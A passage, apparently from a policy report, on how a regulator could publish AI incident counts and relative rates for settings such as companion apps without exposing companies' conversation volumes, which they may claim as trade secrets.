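Companies may also say that their number of conversations is a trade secret. AER's *Network performance report 2026* (2026) offers a partial precedent, since it withholds some confidential financial inputs but publishes the measures calculated from them. This takes more care with AI incidents, because if a report gives 27 incidents and a rate of 1.80 per million conversations, anyone can divide the first number by the second to get 15 million conversations.

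The regulator could instead collect the full figures and publish each cell's incident count with the ratio of its incident rate to the average for its setting. The entry for companion apps in the South would be 27 incidents and a rate 3.0 times the average, with an interval from 2.0 to 4.4. Readers could work out that the South has a tenth of all companion-app use, but not how many conversations that is.
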